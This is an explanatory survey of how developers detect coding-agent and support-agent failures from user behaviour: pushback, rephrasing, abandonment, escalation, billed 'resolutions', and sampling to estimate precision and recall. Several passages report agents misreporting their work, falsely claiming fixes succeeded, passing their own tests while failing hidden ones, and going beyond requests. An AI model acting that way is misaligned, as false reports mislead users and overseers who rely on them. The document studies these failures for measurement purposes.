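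Even a perfect detector of annoyance would miss many failures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that the report was wrong or unsupported. A language model labelled the emotion in 849 user messages from these exchanges and found dissatisfaction in 40.3%, compared with 17.9% of 849 random messages from other SWE-chat sessions. About 60% of the messages from the exchanges about faulty reports therefore showed no dissatisfaction.

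Suppose that 10% of all messages concern a failure of this kind. By the formula for precision given earlier, a dissatisfied message would concern one in

0.10 × 0.403 / (0.10 × 0.403 + 0.90 × 0.179) = 20%

of cases. Some of the other 80% would be complaints about different failures, so the precision for failures of any kind would be higher.

### Similarity between successive requests

A user who gets a bad answer often asks again. To detect this, a program can compare each request with the one before it, as the rules of Chen and colleagues do. A simple measure is

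similarity = words found in both messages / different words in the two messages together.

"How does login work" and "how does login work for admin accounts" share four of their seven distinct words, so their word-overlap similarity is 0.57. But the user may well have received a good answer to the first question and now be asking about a detail. "Fix the login test" and "it still fails" share no words, so they score zero, although the second message reports a failure. A program that compares meanings would catch more rewordings, but it would still match the two login questions.

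Developers of voice assistants used rephrasing as a sign of failure before coding agents existed. Someone who asks for a song and hears the wrong one will often repeat the request with the full title. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy et al., 2019) describes how Amazon's Alexa learned which rewordings fixed which requests by pooling such pairs across many customers. One person who rewords a request may have decided to ask for something different, but if thousands of people reword the same request in the same way, the assistant is probably misunderstanding it. Developers of coding agents can't use this method as easily, because their users' requests are tied to particular projects and rarely recur.

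### Models that read the conversation

A language model can use the conversation to work out what a message refers to. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues had a model sort pushback into three kinds:

- A correction redirects the agent or supplies something it lacked, such as "you changed the wrong file".
- A rejection refuses the work without giving a specific fix, such as "undo that".
- A failure report describes something broken, such as "this still doesn't work".

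*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives a clear example of a user reporting a failure. The user's program couldn't find its database tables, and the agent added code that it said would create them. The user restarted the server and reported the same errors. The agent then found that its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. A word list might have missed this report, and the agent's false claim of success would have gone uncorrected if the user hadn't tried the program.

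Context doesn't prevent every mistake. Suppose the agent has failed twice to line up a button and the user politely gives up, writing, "OK, leave it as it is and commit." Baumann and colleagues told their model to lean towards "no pushback" when a message reads like a next step and contains no negative reaction, so it would probably miss this case. They also told the model to lean towards pushback if it is uncertain and sees words like "undo" or "wrong". A user who writes "undo my last commit, I was on the wrong branch" could trigger that rule by describing their own mistake.

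GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a message was pushback in 83 of 100 test cases, only slightly more than the 79 for the small model that labelled SWE-chat. Two people labelling separately agreed on 85 of 90 messages (94%), so most of the models' errors were probably on messages that people would agree on.

### Pushback in sessions that went well

The pushback rate of 45.7% in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions is uncertain because of these errors. The true rate would be about 25% if all of the small model's 21 errors in 100 were false alarms, and about 67% if all were misses. It would be about 43% if the model was equally accurate on messages with and without pushback.

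But a different model gave 87.5% of all SWE-chat sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. Sessions average almost 13 prompts, so at this rate of pushback an average session would contain about six objections, though a few long sessions raise both averages. Users evidently push back often in sessions where the agent achieves something.

A rating of 50 is a low bar, because the instructions give 50 to 69 to sessions that made real progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. A rating of 70 or higher means the agent met the user's main goal. The share would also fall to 70% if SWE-chat were missing 20% of all sessions because users threw the work away, and each missing session deserved a zero.

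The rating also depends partly on pushback, because the judge counts correcting and re-explaining as signs of a bad experience. This should lower the ratings of sessions with many corrections, so it can't explain why so many sessions with pushback did well.

### Whether a correction is a failure

Some corrections are how people specify what they want. The most common user type in SWE-chat, found in 39.2% of sessions, is what Baumann and colleagues call the expert nitpicker, who keeps the same goal throughout and sends precise adjustments. On average, a user's most frequent type accounts for 74.5% of their sessions, so correcting the agent seems to be partly a habit. Potts and Sudhof's finding that skilled users complain more is consistent with this.

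Pushback also depends on the type of task. It followed 74% of prompts in a group about the visible parts of websites and apps. People often don't know how a page should look until they have seen a version of it, and its flaws are easy to see. The high rate may reflect how easily users can judge the result as much as how often the agent gets it wrong.

However, corrections take time even when the session ends well. For the false reports described above, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent work, not counting the time users spent reading and typing. A developer can reasonably count such corrections to measure how much effort the agent demands, but the same count would be a misleading measure of whether the task got done.

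The users in these cases were usually right to object. The researchers compared 395 disputed claims with the records of what the agent had done and identified a false or unsupported part in 339 (86%). The records were insufficient to judge the other 56. However, the study included only disputes in which the agent had conceded, so the share of all corrections that are justified is probably lower.

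Researchers also disagree about which messages count as signs of failure. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which examines rewards for training coding agents, gives rules for labelling a user's reply as positive, neutral or negative. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, build simulated users from recorded sessions and use their own test for pushback. Some messages get opposite labels under the two papers' rules.

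| The user's message | Pushback or negative | Not pushback, or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the plan without any complaint | Baumann and colleagues | *The Verification Horizon* |
| Adds a fact the agent could not have known | Baumann and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| Asks "why did you use a list here?" | Kim and colleagues, if the user doubts the choice | Baumann and colleagues |

Requests for clarification are similarly hard to label. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which uses coding conversations to evaluate models, counts them as negative feedback if they suggest that the previous answer failed. The labeller therefore has to guess whether the user is confused by a poor answer or wants to know more about a good one.

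Because of these differences, a pushback rate means little without the rules for what counts as pushback. The 45.7% includes messages from people who changed their minds, and a team that excluded those messages would report a lower rate for the same agent and users.

### A stricter count of objections

Tang and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting only episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended and the developer objected. A model read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an instruction several messages earlier. The model had to support every episode with quotations.

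This first pass proposed 29,896 episodes. A second pass by the same model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 (53.9%). Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. If everything the second pass discarded was wrong, about half of the proposed episodes were genuine (0.539 × 0.93 ≈ 50%).

The first pass made two kinds of mistake. In 42% of the discarded episodes, the model criticised behaviour that the developer had not objected to. In the other 58%, it drew conclusions from things the log didn't show. Most often, it claimed that the agent hadn't carried out a task when the agent might have done so outside the recorded chat. It also treated sessions that ended early as failures. Some of these discarded episodes may have been real failures, but the log lacked the evidence to confirm them.

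When Tang and colleagues removed the definitions of eight typical mistakes from the instructions for the second pass, the share of episodes kept in a test rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the extra episodes, and 27 were false alarms. A developer who builds such a detector therefore has to check its output by hand, because a reasonable-sounding prompt can let through thousands of errors.

The kinds of failure differed between agents built into a code editor and agents that run in a terminal.

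| What the developer objected to | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| It misunderstood what the developer wanted | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| It misreported its own work | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| It wrote faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| It went beyond the request | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Misunderstandings often began with a vague request. One developer asked for pagination, got a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled, and had to ask how to reach the next page. The agent's choice was plausible, and in 44% of the misunderstandings the developer had left out something important. These episodes show that the developer didn't get what they wanted, but a better agent wouldn't necessarily have guessed right. The agent could have asked for the missing detail instead of guessing.

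Terminal sessions had 5.1 episodes per 100 user turns, far below SWE-chat's 45.7% pushback rate, even though many of the sessions came from SWE-chat. One reason is that an episode can span several messages. If each episode took 4.3 further turns, as the false reports did, episodes would account for about 22 of every 100 turns, still less than half the pushback rate. The rest of the gap probably comes from the narrower definition of an episode and the instructions to leave out doubtful cases. In a sample of 30 sessions, reviewers gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for finding all the valid episodes, so it doesn't seem to have missed most objections.

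That score covers only objections that developers put into words, so it misses cases where a developer silently throws away the agent's work or fixes a line by hand. A developer can correct a small bug in seconds, but has to write to the agent to make it stop ignoring an instruction. The study therefore probably understates the share of failures that involve faulty code and overstates the share that involve ignored instructions.

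The chat showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Developers may have fixed problems themselves far more often than the chats show, because they would have had little reason to mention it.

### Separating objections from new information

Another problem is that a user's later requests may be new. Kim and colleagues broke 89 recorded sessions down into 491 things that users wanted, and 291 of these (59%) came with a condition that had to be met before the user would raise them. In one session, the user asked for a command to print a short hint only after a review of the agent's code suggested it. Leaving the hint out earlier wasn't a failure by the agent, because nobody had thought of it yet.

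Their test for pushback follows the same logic. A model reads what the agent did and what the user wrote next, and labels the message as pushback if the user corrects, rejects or interrupts the work, or changes course because of what the agent did. The message is not pushback if the user answers a question, moves on after finished work or adds information the agent could not have had. In the login example, "use the other test database" is new information if neither the user nor the project files had mentioned a second database, but it is a correction if the project's instructions already named the right one. They tell the model not to judge from tone alone, so a politely expressed doubt can count as pushback.

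Kim and colleagues also tested whether avoiding the behaviour that users had objected to would help. For each of the 89 sessions, they replayed the work with one agent instructed to repeat that behaviour and another instructed to avoid it, while a simulated user replied to both. The score for each replay was

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1),

where neither count includes the opening request. An agent therefore did better by meeting more goals or by needing fewer messages. The agent that avoided the behaviour scored higher in 52 sessions and lower in 23, with ties in the rest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

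This suggests the objections concerned behaviour that slowed the work down. But the test is partly circular, since the simulated user came from the same recordings and tended to object to the same behaviour, and every objection used up a message. With three other simulated user designs, the difference between the agents was small enough to be due to chance.

Real users checked the simulation but not the pushback labels. Sixteen people read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly so and 13% as not like them. Three found the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go, which matters for a method meant to reproduce objections. Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the messages labelled as pushback had been objections, which would have been a more direct check because the people who wrote the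 messages know what they meant.

### Learning from what users write

A correction often contains the right answer, which makes it a possible source of training data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that feedback in ordinary chats was informative about users but noisy as a training signal. Using the content of the feedback, and not just whether it was positive or negative, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The feedback's usefulness also depended on the quality of the user's original request.

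Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the content of users' messages more directly. Their method compares a model's original answer with the answer it would have given after seeing the user's next message, then trains the model towards the second answer. The method doesn't require labelling each message as good or bad, but the model can still learn the wrong lesson if the user has changed their mind.

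*The Verification Horizon* uses labelling rules meant to avoid such mistakes. If a user pastes an error that came from running the agent's solution, the reply counts as negative even without a complaint. If the error clearly came from the user's own changes or a network outage, the reply is neutral. A lone "okay" is also neutral. The labeller has to know where an error came from, which the message may not show.

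## Abandoned sessions and requests for a human

Many sessions end without any reaction from the user. In the login example, the developer may run the test, see it pass and close the terminal, or may give up on the agent and fix the bug by hand. The developer stops typing in both cases, which makes leaving the most ambiguous of the signals. The labels from Potts and Sudhof's models barely agreed on which users had left unsatisfied, even though the models had whole conversations as input.

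Customers using an AI support agent can also ask for a human. These requests are easier to detect than abandonment, but they have several possible causes, and customers who don't ask may still have an unsolved problem.

### Good abandonment in web search

Search companies used to treat a search without a click as a failure, but this became harder to defend once results pages began to show answers such as weather reports and exchange rates. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for a search in which the results page met the user's need without a click or another search.

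The researchers took 3,600 abandoned searches from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008. A search counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked a result nor searched again for 24 hours. They first judged, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could have answered it. "1 USD in GBP" passed, but "free ringtones" did not, because the user has to visit a site to download one. The shares that passed, including doubtful cases, are an upper limit on good abandonment, in which the user leaves because the results page answered the query.

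| | Phone searches | PC searches |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues then examined the results pages Google had shown. On average, the pages clearly or possibly answered 70% of the phone searches that had passed and 56% of the PC searches.

These are the researchers' guesses, since nobody asked the searchers. One of the three researchers had searched for "iupui" on a phone while watching a basketball game, just to find out which university the letters stood for. The results page gave the name. The researchers would have classed this search as an attempt to reach a university's website, and therefore as a bad abandonment.

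### Telling satisfied users from defeated ones

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) asked sixty people to use a phone to answer five simple questions, such as a celebrity's hair colour, and to rate their satisfaction with each task. The researchers analysed 461 searches without a click and labelled 148 of them (32%) as satisfied.

The assumption that users were satisfied whenever they neither clicked nor reworded the search was right only 45% of the time in this study. It was right 49% of the time in a larger set of 3,489 searches from a digital assistant's logs, which paid judges had labelled.

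Williams and colleagues tried to do better by using what happened on the screen. They estimated how long a user spent reading an answer as

reading time = sum of (seconds each view stayed on screen × share of that view filled by the answer).

Users who spent more time reading per pixel of the answer tended to be satisfied, while those who swiped more tended to be dissatisfied. A classifier that combined such measures with details of the session was right 75% of the time, a modest gain over the 68% it would have scored by calling every search a failure. The 75% may also be too high. The researchers labelled every search before the last one in a task as unsatisfied, so whether the user searched again helped determine the label and was also one of the classifier's inputs.

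Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* that earlier work had predicted good abandonment only offline, using hand-labelled data. Developers of coding agents have an advantage because they can often see whether the user committed or deleted the agent's work after leaving the session.

### When a session counts as over

A log shows when a user last wrote, but usually not whether they meant to come back. Developers therefore choose a timeout, a period of silence after which they treat the session as over. The choice can change the abandonment rate a lot, because a short timeout counts users who return later as having abandoned the session.

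| Timeout | Users who had written again | Abandonment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 600 | 40% |
| 24 hours | 750 | 25% |
| 72 hours | 800 | 20% |
| 7 days | 820 | 18% |

The rate more than halves although the users' behaviour is the same in every row. A longer timeout catches more of the people who come back, but the team has to wait longer for its results. After a longer gap, a returning user is also more likely to have a new problem, which a simple timeout would treat as part of the old session.

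The right inactivity cutoff depends on its purpose. Baumann and colleagues exclude any period of more than two minutes without user or agent activity when they measure how long SWE-chat sessions take. A developer who spends five minutes reading the agent's code may count as idle under this rule, so it would be far too short for deciding that someone had left.

### Sessions that never reached the dataset

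A timeout can't help with sessions that are missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could matter for SWE-chat, which may lack sessions in which the user threw away all of the agent's work. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If a is the share of all sessions that are missing, and each missing session deserves a zero, the true average is

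73.2 × (1 − a).

| Share of all sessions missing | Average success rating |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

With almost 18,000 recorded sessions, a missing share of 20% would mean about 4,500 missing sessions. Nobody knows the real number.

A zero is also a harsh score for some of these sessions. A developer might ask the agent to explain a function or try out an idea, learn what they needed and commit no code. If 20% of all sessions were missing and a fair average score for them was 50, including them would lower the overall average only to 68.6. A company that logs every session from the start can avoid missing sessions, though it still has to work out why users left.

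### Escalation, containment and resolution

Customer-service teams call a conversation escalated if the agent passes it to a person, contained if no person takes part, and resolved if the customer's problem is solved. Escalation and containment show who handled the conversation, but not whether the customer got what they needed.

Even escalation needs a careful definition. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs that check an agent's conduct, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket for one, promises that one will get in touch or links directly to a live chat. Giving out a phone number doesn't count. An agent that told every customer to phone the company would therefore have no recorded escalations, even though people would have to handle every request.

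*SCOPE* separately checks whether the conversation called for an escalation. The agent is right if it escalates a case that needs a person or keeps one that doesn't. A plain escalation rate mixes necessary escalations with unnecessary ones, and it leaves out customers who needed a person and never got one.

### Why customers end up with a person

A handoff to a person can be evidence that the agent lacks a tool, even if it understood the request. According to Gupta and colleagues, the first version of Nubank's card-delivery agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. A later version could issue a replacement card itself, which removed the need for a handoff in the most common type of case.

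Other handoffs happen because company rules require them. *Helping Customers in Distress* describes a bank agent whose job includes routing customers to people. In tests, its precision and recall for handoffs were both above 90%, so fewer than one in ten of its handoffs was a mistake.

Customers may also want a human before the conversation begins. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% said companies that use generative AI for customer service must provide access to a human. Those customers may not all intend to use that option. In a separate survey, Gartner (2026) found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so a customer may ask for a human because of a different chatbot's mistakes.

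The timing of the request helps separate these cases. Customers who ask for a person in their first message can't be reacting to anything the agent has done in that conversation. A request made after the customer has explained the same problem three times is much stronger evidence that the agent failed.

### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges companies $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution", which requires 24 hours of silence, according to Fin's pricing page. The table follows the rules that Sher gives Intercom's customers in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

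| What the customer does | How Intercom counts it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | Confirmed resolution | Yes |
| Gets an answer, is frustrated and just leaves | Assumed resolution | Yes |
| Leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | Abandoned | No |
| Asks for a person, then goes silent when Fin collects details first | Resolved | Yes |
| Asks for a person, and Fin hands over by default | Escalated | No |

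The second and third customers both go silent, but Intercom labels them differently because of Fin's last message. An agent could therefore raise its resolution rate by guessing more often and asking fewer questions, without solving more problems.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 customers confirm that Fin helped, 500 leave silently after an answer and 300 ask for a person. The resolution rate is 70%. If all the silent customers gave up, the share whose problems Fin solved would be only 20%. If silence meant satisfaction as often as in the phone study by Williams and colleagues (45%), the share would be 42.5%. Support conversations differ from searches, so the real figure could easily be higher or lower.

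Zendesk, another large vendor, has a stricter rule for its messaging agents. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the company waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has a model confirm that the agent's response was relevant. This should exclude some bad answers, but a relevant answer can still fail to solve the problem.

Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Customers who send an email or phone instead start a new record, as evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, points out on Intercom's user forum. One user who replied had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful of wrongly counted resolutions. That is somewhat reassuring, though it comes from one company, and an auditor may not recognise customers who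 gave up silently. Another user recommended matching customers across channels for 72 hours and then for seven days after each resolution, and reading a sample because some returns concern new problems. (Several people in the discussion sell or plan to sell tools for this kind of audit.)

### What happened to contained customers

A company can raise its containment rate by making it hard to reach a person, so many problems may go unsolved even when the rate is high. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) describes a Qualtrics survey in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit.

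An experiment at Alibaba allows a more direct comparison. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 service workers on the shopping site Taobao in August 2024. For 302 of them, chosen at random, an AI agent handled simple chats under the worker's supervision. The worker took over if an algorithm detected an unhappy customer or a problem beyond the agent's abilities, and could also step in unprompted.

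The researchers matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a person had handled throughout. They compared ratings on a five-point scale and how often customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Repeat contacts, compared with a person | Rating, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | 0.6 points lower (not significant) | 0.86 lower |
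| Algorithm escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | 0.4 points higher (not significant) | 0.01 lower (not significant) |
| Algorithm escalated an unhappy customer | 8.6% | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 3.2 points lower (p < 0.1) | 0.52 lower |

The contained chats did about as well as human chats on repeat contacts but got much lower ratings. Chats that the algorithm escalated for technical reasons matched human chats on both measures. A team that counted containment as success and escalation as failure would have ranked the contained chats above these escalated ones, even though customers rated the contained chats lower.

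Wang and colleagues think customers rated the contained chats lower because they disliked the agent's communication style, since its answers didn't lead to more repeat contacts. That is plausible, but customers who gave up wouldn't have made contact again either. The comparison also probably makes the contained chats look better than they should. They exclude any chats that the algorithm or the worker escalated for signs of trouble, whereas the matched human chats could include ones that turned out to be difficult. The agent dates from 2024, so the differences may be larger or smaller in current systems.

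Repeat contacts were common no matter who handled the chat. People handled most of the 680,676 chats in the study, and 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week. The end of a chat is therefore weak evidence that the problem is solved, even when a person was involved.

Surveys and containment can also rank improvements differently. At Nubank, a new debt-management agent raised the customer survey score by 40 percentage points but the self-service rate by only 2.9. A new credit-limit agent raised the survey score by 4.5 points and the self-service rate by 7.5.

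Expert review can find errors that neither measure reveals. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a live test in which a support agent had an automation rate of 80.8%. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed, compared with 25.9% in the control group. A separate assessment of 722 of the agent's conversation segments found a critical-error rate of 0.7%. After launch, the daily automation rate averaged between 84.4% and 87.8% in each of four weeks, but that increase alone doesn't show whether errors became more or less common.

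*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) examined 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform, only 5.55% of which customers had rated. GPT-5.4 read the transcripts and tried to identify the 355 conversations rated 1 to 3. It found 31% of them, and about half of the conversations it flagged had received low ratings. One customer politely discussed a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent and gave the lowest possible rating. The study comes from a company that sells this kind of analysis. It excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, so it leaves out customers who asked one question, read the answer and left.

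## How to test a signal against labelled failures

A signal's precision and recall depend on the product, its users and how often its agent fails, so a team has to measure them on its own sessions. The test takes six steps.

1. Choose one meaning of failure and write down how labellers should recognise it. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which tries to predict failed support conversations early, counts a conversation as failed if the problem went unsolved or the customer was unhappy. A signal could do well against that definition by detecting only unhappiness.
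2. Fix the signal's rule before looking at any labels. Adeniji and colleagues revised one of their automatic rules after a reviewer had exposed its mistakes. On the same sessions, its agreement with the reviewer about which tool errors mattered rose from 14 of 18 to 18 of 18. They treat such figures as an upper bound, because a fair test needs new sessions.
3. Separate the flagged sessions from the unflagged ones and draw a random sample from each.
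4. Label both samples in mixed order, without showing labellers the signal or which sessions it flagged.
5. Estimate precision and recall, with an interval around each.
6. Repeat the test after the product changes. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, give similar advice about automated judges, which they would recheck after a relevant change and not on fixed dates.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a signal flags 500 of 10,000 sessions. Labellers read 100 of the flagged sessions and find 60 failures, then read 200 of the unflagged ones and find 20.

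| | All sessions | Sessions read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 950 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 80 | 1,250 |

Precision is 60%, and recall is 300 out of 1,250, or 24%.

Scaling up the counts is essential because each flagged session that a labeller reads represents 5 sessions, while each unflagged one represents 47.5. A team that used the raw counts would find that the signal flagged 60 of the 80 failures and wrongly report a recall of 75%.

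The recall estimate is also quite uncertain. A 95% interval for 20 failures in 200 sessions runs from about 6.6% to 14.9%, which means between 620 and 1,420 missed failures. Recall could be anywhere from about 17% to 32%, even if the team knew the exact number of flagged failures. The interval for precision is 50% to 69%, and including that uncertainty barely widens the range for recall.

Any extra reading should therefore go to unflagged sessions. If labellers read 800 of them in total and again found that 10% had failed, the range for recall would narrow to between 20% and 28%. At 20 minutes per session, reading the 600 extra sessions would take 200 hours.

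A single random sample of 300 sessions would be simpler, but it would contain only about 15 flagged ones. If 9 of those had failed, the interval for precision would run from 36% to 80%.

Labelling only flagged sessions can never reveal recall, because all the missed failures are in the other group. The same 60 failures in 100 flagged sessions are compatible with very different results:

| Failure rate in unflagged sessions | Missed failures | Recall |
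|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 76% |
| 10% | 950 | 24% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 10% |

Even if labellers found no failures in 200 unflagged sessions, the true failure rate among unflagged sessions could be about 1.5%. At that rate, the signal would miss about 140 failures and have a recall of 68%.

### When the label copies the signal

A labeller who reads an angry message, or sees that the user stopped the agent, is more likely to call the session a failure. The label then matches the signal whether or not the agent failed.

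This contamination can make a worthless signal look good. Suppose anger is unrelated to failure, so 10% of sessions fail with or without it. The 500 flagged sessions then contain 50 failures and 450 successes. If the anger leads labellers to count 250 of those successes as failures, they will report 300 failures. Measured precision is then 60% and recall 24%, as in the worked example, and reading more sessions wouldn't expose the mistake. SWE-chat's success ratings, described earlier, have this problem for both interruptions and pushback.

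Seeing an automatic flag can influence labellers too. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, the reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all of them in a single step for 67 of 90 sessions. The researchers later had two people label a random sample without seeing any labels. Against these labels, a flag for agents that silently replaced a wrong tool result had a precision of 75% to 87% and a recall of 50% to 71%. That flag describes the agent's behaviour, but the same design would work for user signals.

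One remedy is to cut the transcript just before the user reacts. In the login example, the labeller would see the request, the agent's edits and its closing report, but not the user's message that login still fails. The team has to cut the unflagged sessions at similar points, or the labeller will be able to recognize the flagged ones by their missing endings. To test interruptions as a signal, the team also has to cut off some uninterrupted turns in the middle.

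Labellers who can't see the user's reaction will miss some real failures. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found failures in 45 of 194 conversations, and most could be understood only with the user's note about the outcome. A team can ask labellers for one verdict before they see the reaction and another afterwards, and can then test the signal against the first. When the verdict changes, either the reaction swayed the labeller or the user knew something the transcript didn't show.

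Tests and final states can label failures without relying on anyone's impressions, provided that the agent didn't write the tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add to a project in stages, agents often finished a stage with their own test passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

A label can depend on the signal even if no labeller sees both. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared users' replies to a coding agent with whether the agent's code survived. The model that labelled the replies never saw what happened to the code. When users asked the agent to remove or revert something, the success rate was 13 percentage points lower. But an agent that obeys such a request deletes the code, however good it was. To test this signal properly, a team would need a label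 that the request can't change, such as whether the code passed independent tests before the user replied.

### Agreement, accuracy and validity

A team that uses a model judge to label failures has to check the judge too. Agreement is how often two labellers give the same answer, and accuracy is how often a labeller's answers match a trusted reference. A label is valid if it measures what the team means by failure. A judge can score well on agreement and accuracy and still produce invalid labels, which are useless for testing a signal.

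For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues checked agreement and accuracy. For each main labelling task, two of them developed the labelling rules on 10 examples, labelled 90 more separately, and then settled their disagreements to produce 100 reference labels. The team tried 9 to 11 models on each task, with two to four versions of the instructions, and generally kept the best combination.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Chosen judge against the reference |
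|---|---|---|
| Pushback, yes or no | 94% | 79% |
| Pushback, four categories | 89% | 67% |
| Session success, from 0 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The success figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means identical scores. All the judges' figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 100 examples to choose the judges and to measure them.

Even people find success harder to judge than pushback. The two annotators ranked sessions in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.76) but often gave them quite different scores. The judge's 0.60 was usually measured against the average of two people's scores, which contains less random error than either score alone, so it doesn't show that the judge rates sessions better than a person does.

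These checks also can't show that the success rating is valid. The annotators read transcripts containing the same complaints and interruptions, so they may have made the same mistake as the judge. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Adeniji and colleagues used a rule to detect whether an agent had checked a tool's result. The rule matched the reviewer in 67 of 81 sessions (83%), but its kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer had answered "no" in 75 of the sessions, so labelling every session "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time.

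Human raters and model judges can agree closely on a signal that does not predict failure, as Bodhwani and colleagues found. Three people gave satisfaction ratings to 150 conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Their ratings agreed closely, and two model judges' scores correlated with them at 0.83 and 0.85. Yet 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A team that checked its judge only against these ratings would have trusted it, even though its scores did not indicate whether the agent had completed the task.

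Judges can do better with more evidence. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed. Among those accepted by a judge that could see the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, 20% had failed. The judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.73 (guessing gives 0.5). In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), however, no judge got above 0.65 on the same benchmark, even with the full task specification. Agents made confident claims whether or not their actions had succeeded, and the judges took those claims as evidence.

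A judge's errors carry over into the estimates for the signal. Suppose the team in the worked example uses a judge that recognises 62% of failures and wrongly labels 11% of successes as failures. Hong and colleagues found these rates for the best model in their test, though it was distinguishing answers that users had received badly from those they had received well. The judge would label 41.6% of the flagged sessions and 16.1% of the unflagged ones as failures, so the signal would appear to have a precision of 42% and a recall of 12%, which is half its true recall.

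A team that has measured the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true failure rate = (judged failure rate − f) / (r − f),

where r is now the judge's recall and f its false alarm rate. For the unflagged sessions, this gives (0.161 − 0.11) / (0.62 − 0.11) = 10%, the right answer. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If it sees the users' reactions, it probably doesn't.

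### Comparing users with themselves

A signal can also look informative because some users both show it more often and have more failures. Suppose two users have 1,000 sessions each. One works on hard tasks, swears in 20% of sessions and has a failure rate of 30%. The other works on easier tasks, swears in 2% of sessions and has a failure rate of 5%. For each user, swearing is equally common in failed and successful sessions.

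| | Sessions with swearing | Failures among them | Failure rate with swearing | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| Second user | 20 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Both together | 220 | 61 | 28% | 17.5% |

When pooled across users, the sessions with swearing seem much worse than average, but the first user's swearing doesn't help predict which of that user's sessions failed. The team should therefore compare each user's flagged sessions with the same user's unflagged ones, then average the differences.

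*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that longer runs can be more or less likely to fail, depending on whether researchers compare runs by the same agent or runs on the same task.

New users have no reliable baseline of their own. A common solution is to start from the average for all users and give a person's own record more weight as it grows:

estimated usual rate = (k + mp) / (n + m),

where the user showed the signal in k of n sessions, p is the average rate for everyone, and m sets how many sessions' worth of weight the average gets. If a user has sworn in 1 of 3 sessions, p is 10% and m is 10, the estimate is 2/13, or 15%. The raw figure would be 33%.

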